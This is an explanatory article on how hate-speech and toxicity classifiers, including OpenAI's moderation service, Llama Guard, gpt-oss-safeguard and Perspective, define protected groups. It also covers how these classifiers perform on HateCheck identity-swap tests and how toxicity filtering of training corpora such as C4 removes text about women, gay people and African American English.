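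The choice of names also widened the gaps. Five of the eight terms for sexual orientation appear to have been slurs, while the interest groups had neutral names such as "animal rights activists", so the slurs probably account for part of the difference between 0.822 and 0.500. The three occupational terms also seem to have been names for sex workers, so their high average is weak evidence of how the service treats insults to lawyers or taxi drivers.

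The scores for two individual groups give better evidence of what OpenAI's list does. Religion is on the list and political ideology isn't, and neither of these names is a slur:

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
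| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

The sentences were otherwise identical, yet the gap in OpenAI's scores was about three times the next largest. A classifier trained on a category that includes religion but not ideology should produce this kind of gap. A general left-wing bias would more likely have produced the opposite gap, because Christians are the dominant religious group in the United States and "woke" is a label for people on the left. This comparison covers only one pair of groups, so it can't rule out such a bias elsewhere, and it used a newer model than the one Rozado tested.

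The classifier still applied the list only loosely. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags text as hate at a score of about 0.40. Sentences about "woke people" averaged just above that, though under the written definition they should have scored close to 0. The wording of the insults may partly explain this, since telling people to "go back to where they came from" suggests hostility to foreigners whatever group the sentence names.

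*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an article about the study from the researchers' own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, describes OpenAI's service as less consistent in its decisions than the others. The basis is the wide spread of its scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.369, compared with 0.169 for Mistral's. But a wide spread isn't necessarily a fault. If half of the sentences attacked groups on the list, a classifier that followed the list perfectly would score half of them 1 and half 0, and its standard deviation would be 0.5. Mistral's scores varied less because nearly all of them were high.

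Scores for the positive sentences suggest that OpenAI's newer model gives less weight to a group's name than some rivals do. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. OpenAI's score is not clearly better, because "All KKK members are great people" expresses support for a racist organisation. OpenAI's service also scored positive sentences that called people by racial slurs between 0.018 and 0.142, while Claude scored them between 0.855 and 0.998. OpenAI's approach is more likely to leave reclaimed slurs unflagged, but also more likely to miss a sarcastic attack.

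Most of the audits' evidence concerns short texts. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) points out that the usual datasets poorly represent the stories people write with language models, and examines whether moderation would block stories about people's identities and experiences.

### Favouritism or over-moderation?

Rozado argues that treating people differently by sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation is usually "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, reported the results amid wider complaints of left-wing bias in OpenAI's products.

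This criticism is strongest when comparing how the classifier treats women and men. OpenAI's definition covers gender without favouring either sex, so a classifier that is more lenient about insults to men fails by the company's own standard. OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention a policy of treating groups differently, and a developer who reads it would expect equal treatment. A defender could still argue, as Facebook's researchers did, that a missed attack on a marginalised group does more harm.

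For political groups, the objection has to be that OpenAI's list of protected groups leaves them out. Rozado mentions religion and politics together as partly chosen characteristics, so why does OpenAI protect only religion? One answer is that parties seek power over everyone else, so people need more freedom to attack their supporters. The harassment category partly meets the objection, because an insult to Republicans can now set off the overall flag. But a classifier meant to detect abuse of "any target" may now also flag ordinary political comments such as "Republicans are corrupt".

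The higher scores for some minorities can also disadvantage them by causing more false positives, as Perspective's did. Rozado would describe the higher scores as extra protection and Hartmann and colleagues would describe them as over-moderation, but the same classifier error could cause both. Correcting that error could make the service fairer to both gay and straight people.

A new audit could separate the effects of the list of protected groups from other bias by reporting both the hate and harassment scores for each insult. If insults to Republicans score low for hate but high for harassment, the list only changes which label they get. If they score low for both, the service protects Republicans less. None of the three audits reported this comparison. Rozado couldn't make it, Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score from several categories, and Fasching and Lelkes left harassment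 for later research.

### The five test sentences

The table applies OpenAI's written definitions. "Disgusting" is a derogatory generalisation, so it fits grade H1.

| Group | June 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | hate | hate |
| White men | hate | hate |
| Black children | probably hate | probably hate |
| Immigrants | probably not covered | probably harassment |
| Chess players | not covered | harassment |

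OpenAI has no published rule for mixed groups, so the verdict on Black children depends on their race being enough to protect them. The verdict on immigrants depends on reading "nationality" as a particular nationality, not as foreign status. The classifier may label that sentence as hate anyway, since the training data for its first version included a nearly identical sentence labeled as hate.

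## Classifiers that read the definition from a prompt

A website that uses OpenAI's moderation service cannot add immigrants to the groups the service protects from hate. OpenAI chose the eight characteristics, and the classifier learned them from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier infers the policy from what the flagged examples have in common, without being given the written policy. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

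In a newer approach, a language model reads a site's policy with each post and judges whether the post violates it. To protect immigrants, a site would only have to add a word to its policy. But tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the model's verdicts don't always follow the policy's wording.

### A policy in the input

In December 2023, Meta released an early model of this kind, Llama Guard, which checks both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. It was built from Llama 2, a general language model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts, each with a response, and the researchers used three quarters of them for training. Each input contains a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and instructions on what to judge and how to answer. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the numbers of any categories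 violated.

The researchers altered some of the training examples so that the model would use the categories in the prompt rather than those it had learned in training. In some examples, they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, they labeled a violent threat "safe" when the prompt no longer mentioned violence.

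Both alterations removed whole categories. Inan and colleagues do not describe any training examples that removed one characteristic, such as religion, from the hate category and kept the rest. The training was therefore much more likely to make the model's answers depend on whether the list of categories included hate than on which groups the hate category covered.

Inan and colleagues also tested whether Llama Guard could switch to another company's policy. They used OpenAI's public test set and a measure close to average precision, where 1 is perfect:

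| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's categories, with descriptions and two to four examples of each | 0.872 |

Llama Guard, when given examples, slightly outperformed OpenAI's own service on OpenAI's data, where the service scored 0.856. Changing the categories alone raised Llama Guard's score by only 0.010. The test also ignored which category the model assigned, so a model could score well without accounting for the differences between OpenAI's and Meta's lists of protected characteristics.

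### Whom the definitions protect

| System | Whom the hate category protects |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | people attacked for "sensitive personal characteristics", with eight examples: race, color, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity and disability |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | much the same list, with "sex" in place of "gender", plus ethnicity, caste and serious disease |
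| AILuminate (2025) | people demeaned for "sensitive, personal characteristics", with no list |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | whichever groups the developer's policy names |

Llama Guard's first list began with "ex:", which left room for characteristics it didn't mention, such as age. The later wording, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, begins with "i.e.", so the list is meant to be complete. The later list closely matches the one in Meta's rules for Facebook, but omits the partial protection those rules give immigrants.

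AILuminate is a benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers. It sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 of them on hate, and a group of language models judges the answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the hate category partly by what it allows. A chatbot may "demean or dehumanize" people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. It may also write hateful dialogue for a fictional character or discuss hateful views for education. The definition doesn't specify whether age or immigration status counts as a sensitive characteristic, and neither does the one-line version in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Outsiders can't easily find out how the judging models decide, because MLCommons keeps their identity secret to stop developers from using them to get a perfect score.

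OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, has no built-in hate category. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, an online safety organisation, contrasts it with "prebaked" models such as Llama Guard. This slightly overstates the difference, since Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says developers can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions in the prompt. The main difference is that Meta trained the first Llama Guard on examples labelled under one policy, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy it receives.

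The user guide recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, with definitions, criteria, and examples of content that breaks the policy and content that doesn't. It advises against words such as "generally". A vague policy leaves the model to decide whatever the policy doesn't specify. One sample output in the guide treats comparing "a protected class to animals" as unacceptable. A developer who used that phrase without listing the protected groups would leave the model to choose them. Pasting in Reddit's 2020 sentence about majorities would have the same effect.

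### HateCheck

A good test of these models needs sentences that differ only in the group they name. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides such sentences for the classifiers of the time. It defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or individuals because they belong to one. The protected characteristics are race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, age, pregnancy and familial status.

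The researchers interviewed 21 people about what moderation systems get wrong. The interviewees worked at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. From these interviews and earlier research, the researchers developed 29 *functional tests*, each of which checks one ability. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats or insults with altered spelling. The other 11 contain acceptable sentences that look similar, such as counter-speech. The researchers made many of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators checked the labels and almost always agreed with them. After the researchers removed disputed cases, 3,728 sentences remained.

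Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers, including Perspective's identity attack score and a BERT model trained on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues. This table gives the share of sentences that these two classified correctly in some of the tests:

| Example | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[group] are disgusting." | hateful | 89% | 96% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 13% | 4% |
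| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 27% | 16% |
| "Artists are parasites to our society." | not hateful | 36% | 63% |

Both recognised insults but usually also flagged sentences that rejected an insult. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, detected only 9% of the hateful sentences.

The BERT model trained on the Davidson data classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69–74% for the other six groups. A likely cause is the lenient labelling of sexist tweets in that data. A second BERT model, trained on other tweets, was least accurate on sentences about disabled people (37%). Perspective classified about 80% of the sentences correctly for every group.

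HateCheck's definition is symmetric, but its seven groups don't include men, white people or Christians. Like ToxiGen, it therefore can't show whether a classifier misses insults to them. HateCheck also has no groups that combine identities, although some interviewees had asked for more attention to them. One, a Black woman, said she received abuse that was both racial and gendered.

### Seven versions of 421 sentences

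Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model to label every sentence hateful or non-hateful and give a short reason. The first prompt described the task as labeling hate speech but didn't define the term.

The models did far better than the classifiers of 2020. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Perspective's original results give 0.69 on the same measure. MiniMax, which had the lowest score of the four, correctly accepted 146 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, while Perspective had accepted about 27. HateCheck has been public for years, so the new models may have seen some of its sentences in training, but memorization alone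 is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

For comparisons between groups, Wang and Song used only the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misjudges template t when it names group g, and 0 if it is right. If T is the set of templates, the *excess error* for group g is

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h) ]

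where h runs over the other six groups. For each template, the formula compares the result for one group with the average result for the others. Here is an invented example with four hateful templates:

| Template | Version about women | Versions about the other six groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | none missed | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | 3 missed | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 3 | caught | 1 missed | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
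| 4 | caught | none missed | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The differences add up to 1.33, and dividing by four gives 0.33, an excess of 33 percentage points. The miss rate for women (2 of 4) minus the average rate for the other groups (4 of 24) gives the same answer. The formula is fair because every group appears in every template, so no group is tested on harder sentences than the others.

Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for those about other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, which could be chance. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or about 10%, which implies an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare hatred of women with hatred of Muslims would therefore undercount hatred of women, even though the model's overall accuracy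 is about 96%.

When Hy4 missed a statement, it also tended to miss HateCheck's versions of it with altered spelling, so its mistakes were systematic. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer wouldn't close the gap between groups, because the models' stated confidence in their mistakes did not vary consistently by group.

Wang and Song found much less evidence of unequal false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 13 (10.4%) of the acceptable sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But most of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared across groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

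### Adding a definition

Wang and Song then added one line to the prompt, HateCheck's definition with its full list of characteristics, and repeated the test on the 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. These are the excess miss rates in percentage points:

| Model | Group | No definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM | women | 1.6 | 1.5 |
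| Hy4 | immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The definition lists sex, but none of the decreases for women was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged, but their figures don't establish that. DeepSeek's excess fell by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 0.5. With the definition, DeepSeek missed nine statements about women, down from at least 16. The definition may have helped DeepSeek, but it clearly didn't make the model treat women like the other groups.

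The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting attacks on immigrants, by HateCheck's standard. Röttger and colleagues had counted immigrants as a group defined by national origin, but the definition doesn't mention immigrants or immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 attacks that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition".

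HateCheck counts these 13 verdicts as mistakes, but they are a reasonable reading of the text. A site that wants to protect immigrants should name them in its policy. The result is encouraging for prompted policies because it shows that the wording of a list can change a model's verdicts without retraining.

Wang and Song conclude more broadly that models follow a list when it leaves a group out but resist it when it includes one. That seems too general, because the evidence about omissions comes from one model and one group. The two results also concern different parts of the definition. For immigrants, Hy4 decided that the group wasn't protected. For women, the reasons the models gave were mostly that the abuse wasn't directed at women as a group, and a longer list can't settle whether it was.

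A better test of the list would add and remove one characteristic at a time. If a policy protected chess players but not Muslims, a model that followed it would flag insults to chess players as hate speech and would not flag insults to Muslims. Current models might apply the addition more reliably than the removal, because they were trained on a great deal of text in which hostility to Muslims counts as hate speech.

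### "Personal dislike"

Wang and Song compared the reasons a model gave for different versions of the same sentence. Hy4 accepted "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people, Hy4 labeled it hate speech and described it as aversion to trans people as a group. DeepSeek found no protected characteristic in "I have so much disdain for these women" and accepted it, but flagged the version about trans people as an attack on a protected group.

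The researchers examined 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. In 22 of them, Hy4 explained the miss by treating the hostility as personal or denying that it targeted a group, but referred to the group's protected status when explaining its decision on another version. The same contrast appeared in nine of DeepSeek's 16 templates and four of GLM's six, and it persisted after Wang and Song added the definition. When Hy4 missed hostile statements about immigrants, it instead treated some of them as political comment, including one that said letting more immigrants into government would ruin the country.

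Some of these verdicts are easier to defend than Wang and Song suggest, because changing the group named in a sentence can also change what the sentence implies. DeepSeek classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat to one person rather than hate speech, but flagged the same threat when it named any of the other groups. English speakers routinely say "that woman" to mean a particular person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker could have left out, which is better evidence that the trait motivated the threat. DeepSeek could therefore be right that the threat against "that woman" isn't hate speech, though a site should still remove it under another rule.

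This explanation doesn't cover Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", because that sentence is about women in general. HateCheck labels each hateful sentence as an attack on a group or on individuals, so a further analysis could separate the two. If the gap remained for attacks on women in general, the difference between "that woman" and "that trans person" could not explain it.

The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the verdicts. A language model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so Wang and Song treat the reasons as stated criteria, not as an account of how the model works. OpenAI similarly warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy it was supposed to apply.

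The way Wang and Song classified the reasons may also exaggerate the contrast. They searched for set phrases and counted "toward a woman" as a sign that a model had treated hostility as personal, but they had no equivalent phrase for a Muslim or a gay man. The same reason might therefore not count as personal if it was about a Muslim.

### Abuse that targets no group

All four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences, about 9.5 times as many as Wang and Song would have expected if the models' errors were unrelated. In 24 of these cases, the models labelled abuse of an individual or an unprotected group as hate speech. One of the sentences was "You are human garbage."

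This broad idea of hate speech would eliminate the distinction that OpenAI's moderation service makes between hate and harassment. A site that bans only hate speech would also remove ordinary rudeness. The broad idea would distort research as well, because counts of hate speech would include quarrels between individuals.

The models made these mistakes without a definition, and many people use "hate speech" just as loosely. HateCheck's definition might have prevented the mistakes, since it requires a protected group. But Wang and Song added it only for the templates that name one of the seven groups, so their experiment doesn't test this.

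The models thus departed from HateCheck's definition in two ways. They sometimes failed to recognize that an attack on women targeted them as a group, and they often counted abuse unrelated to any group as hate speech. Making a model flag more content overall would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

### How far the results apply

HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial. They isolate the effect of the group's name, but they don't show how often these mistakes occur on real posts, which contain slang, jokes and references to earlier messages. They are all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin, but omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

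All four models came from Chinese developers, so the results may not hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Wang and Song also tested only general models, not models trained specifically for moderation, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard.

The definition in the experiment was also much shorter than the policies OpenAI recommends, and it had no examples. A policy that listed "I can't stand women like you" as a violation would give the model direct guidance on such sentences. Llama Guard's results support the idea that examples help, since they improved its score more than new categories did. Until someone tests a longer policy with examples, we can conclude only that a one-line definition is not enough.

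### Longer policies

Models did poorly in two other tests, which gave them more detailed instructions. In *When Words Wear Masks* (Singhal and Joshi, 2026), three trained annotators labelled 3,296 hateful tweets, using seven labels for the speaker's intent and eight for the likely harm. A tweet could have several labels of each kind. The researchers then gave written definitions of all 15 labels to four leading models of 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

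Singhal and Joshi scored the models with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best scores for the four large models were 0.64 for intent and 0.58 for harm. Much smaller models trained on about 2,000 of the labelled tweets reached 0.90 and 0.83. The large models assigned too many labels, and they matched the annotators' full set of intent labels for at most 8% of tweets. Adding three examples to the prompt sometimes lowered the scores, so examples may not solve the problem concerning women.

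The smaller models had an advantage in this comparison because they could learn the annotators' habits as well as the definitions. For instance, the annotators might read "strategic incitement" more narrowly than its definition does, and only a model trained on their labels could pick that up. But when Singhal and Joshi showed the annotators the large models' answers, the annotators often disagreed, so not all the extra labels were reasonable alternatives. The labels also overlap much more than the entries in a list of protected groups do, and newer models may do better.

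In its own test of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, and GPT-5's reasoning model on 43.2%. This scoring gives low figures even to a model that is usually right under each policy. A model that judged each text under five policies and was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would be right on all five only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, so a site that puts its rules on hate, harassment and spam into one prompt may apply its list of protected groups less reliably than a site that checks each set of rules separately.

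OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on every post. The company uses small classifiers to select posts for closer review, and only those posts go to a model that reads the policy. But if a small classifier was trained on examples whose labels don't treat immigrants as a protected group, it may never flag attacks on them, and adding immigrants to the written policy would change very little.

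A prompted policy is still a good choice for a site whose rules change often, because the site can try out a new wording in hours. But it should test the wording with identity swaps that cover every group on its list and some groups it has deliberately left off.

### The five test sentences

"[group] are disgusting" is one of HateCheck's templates. The first column shows the result of applying the written definition, and the second shows whether the test includes the sentence.

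| Group | Hate speech under HateCheck's definition? | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Women | yes | yes |
| White men | yes | no |
| Black children | yes | no |
| Immigrants | yes, if national origin covers them | yes |
| Chess players | no | no |

HateCheck's definition lists both race and age, so it protects Black children even under a strict combination rule like Facebook's in 2017. The test labels attacks on immigrants "hateful", but a model that applies the definition literally, as Hy4 did, could classify them as not hateful.

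## Filtering training text for toxicity

The language models now used to apply moderation policies learned from enormous collections of text, which developers often filtered first with an older toxicity classifier or a list of banned words. A filtering mistake changes what the model learns about a group rather than hiding anyone's post, and people whose writing is removed from the training data have no way to find out or appeal.

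### Score, drop, train

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in its training text. Much of that text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the simplest kind of filtering, a developer gives every document a toxicity score, drops those above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. A filter that uses a word list removes any page containing even one listed word.

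Unequal false positive rates change how much of the remaining text is about each group. Suppose 2,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 mention group A and another 2,000 mention group B. In each group, 5% of the documents are toxic, and the filter removes 80% of those. It also wrongly removes 20% of the non-toxic documents that mention group A and 2% of those that mention group B, along with 3% of the other 96,000 documents. Of the 96,542 documents left, 1.6% mention group A and 1.9% mention group B, compared with 2% each before filtering.

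| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents removed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless documents removed | 380 of 1,900 | 38 of 1,900 |
| Documents left | 1,540 | 1,882 |
| Share of all text before filtering | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of all text after filtering | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Toxic share of the group's remaining text | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The filter catches attacks on both groups equally well, but group A's share of the text falls by a fifth. The remaining text about group A is also slightly more toxic than the remaining text about group B, because the filter removed so many harmless documents about group A.

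### The C4 word list

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its creators removed every page containing an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex".

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found only 31% in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law and politics.

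Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They read a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore material the list was supposed to catch, but the list also removed some pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

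The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as white-aligned English. The dialect model was built from tweets, so it may have misclassified some profane web pages as African American English, which would inflate the 42% figure.

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages. Judging by the removal rates, its share would have been about 0.11% without the word list, so most of the shortage had other causes. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that the dialect was underrepresented in all 12 open collections they examined, making up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most filters for language, quality and toxicity were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English.

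Word lists also miss abuse that contains no listed word. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used its own word list and found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents, but a classifier found it in 5.75%. The classifier's figure may be too high, because a document counted as toxic if even one sentence was flagged. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text.

### Two studies of detoxified models

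Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested filtering with a classifier in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on versions they had filtered with Perspective. They then had each model continue the openings of web texts, 25 times each. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

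| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | After harmless openings | After toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so nearly everything removed at the strictest threshold was probably harmless. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

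To find where filtering worsened the model's predictions most, the researchers measured *loss*, the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. A higher loss means worse predictions. Before filtering, the loss was almost identical for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for those about female actors. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

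In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four ways of making GPT-2, an already trained model, less toxic. The method closest to filtering was further training on harmless comments. The other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or select the output. With one steering method, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

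Crowdworkers compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets. With all four methods, the detoxified models were worse at staying on topic after an opening in African American English than after one in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which came from the comments Jigsaw released for its 2019 competition. These labels had an imbalance similar to that in Perspective's earlier training data, so steering a model away from toxicity also steers it away from words such as "gay".

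Both studies used models that are very small by current standards, and neither tested the extensive later training that now shapes how a chatbot answers. They are good evidence that a classifier's bias can pass into a language model, but they don't show how large the effect is today.

### What developers do now

It is often hard to find out how developers filter training text for toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about their filters. Reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, mentioned no filter for harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of harmful and "not safe for work" content but describes it only in general terms.

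Open projects give more detail, and their methods differ widely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing pages whose web addresses contained banned words, about 1% of the initial pool. This keeps medical articles that use the word "sex" in their text, but it also keeps abuse on ordinary news sites.

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, according to *Apertus* (2025). If only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four in five of those removed by this fixed cut are acceptable. The labels covered violence and hostility based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and ability, so this filter, unlike Perspective, has a list of characteristics built into it. The newer models in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues,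 2026) are the original ones with further training, so any gaps the first filter left may persist in them.

The labels came from a project to clean public-domain text, which Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe in *Toxicity of the Commons*. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), people labelled a small set of documents, which the developers used to adjust the instructions for a language model, Llama 3.1-8B. That model then labelled the rest, and a classifier trained on its labels did the filtering more than 40 times faster than the language model could. The classifier can therefore inherit the language model's criteria for which groups count as protected.

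*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a classifier to reproduce Perspective's scores because Perspective's rate limits ruled out scoring billions of documents. The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing the data used in later training, relies on Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. In its example settings, the tool accepts texts that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5 and can send the rest to a language model for a second opinion. Sending only these texts to the language model saves money, but a harmless sentence that Detoxify scores above 0.5 is rejected without a second opinion.

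### How much text about each group disappears

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on Common Crawl pages that mentioned people with known biographies. These are the shares of mentions that four of the filters removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Classifier used for Dolma, an open text collection | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
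| Quality filter (similarity to Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% |

The word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, partly because of the pages' subject matter. Among the Western women whose mentions it and the other toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. When people from postcolonial countries and minorities are included, the word list would reduce women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter, whose purpose is unrelated to gender, would change the share more, raising it to 22.1%.

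The study covers only named people, so it doesn't show what happens to sentences about gay people or Muslims in general. It also found odd entries in a second word list, which Davidson and colleagues had derived from Hatebase. The five entries that matched most often included "blacks" and "married to".

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at mentions of gender and origin more broadly. They report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, it doesn't show what share of all sentences about transgender people the C4 list would remove.

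Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter. This figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. Some of the flags were clearly mistakes, though. One flagged sentence, apparently from a review, praises "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" as the most compelling characters.

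### When one instrument does every job

A 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues covered 241 papers on Perspective, 18 of which were critiques. Researchers used Perspective to filter training text in 29 of the other 223 papers, to evaluate language models in 61, and to study online discussion in 50. In the remaining 83, they tested it or compared other classifiers with it.

The last two uses can be circular, because developers may filter training text with Perspective and then use it to test the resulting model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, and Perspective flags 60 toxic ones and 40 harmless ones that mention gay people. The developers filter the training text with Perspective and train a new model. Perspective now flags 30 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones. The number of flags has fallen by 60, but half of that drop comes from harmless texts about gay people that the model no longer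 writes. The problem is worse if the developers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train another classifier, because Perspective will tend to score that classifier's mistakes as correct.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter training text and to evaluate the models, which is a problem where its scores differ from human judgment. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated the model's continuations of tweets in African American English as toxic more often than its continuations of tweets in white-aligned English, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. Human raters did judge the filtered models less toxic overall, which shows that the improvement was not limited to Perspective's scores.

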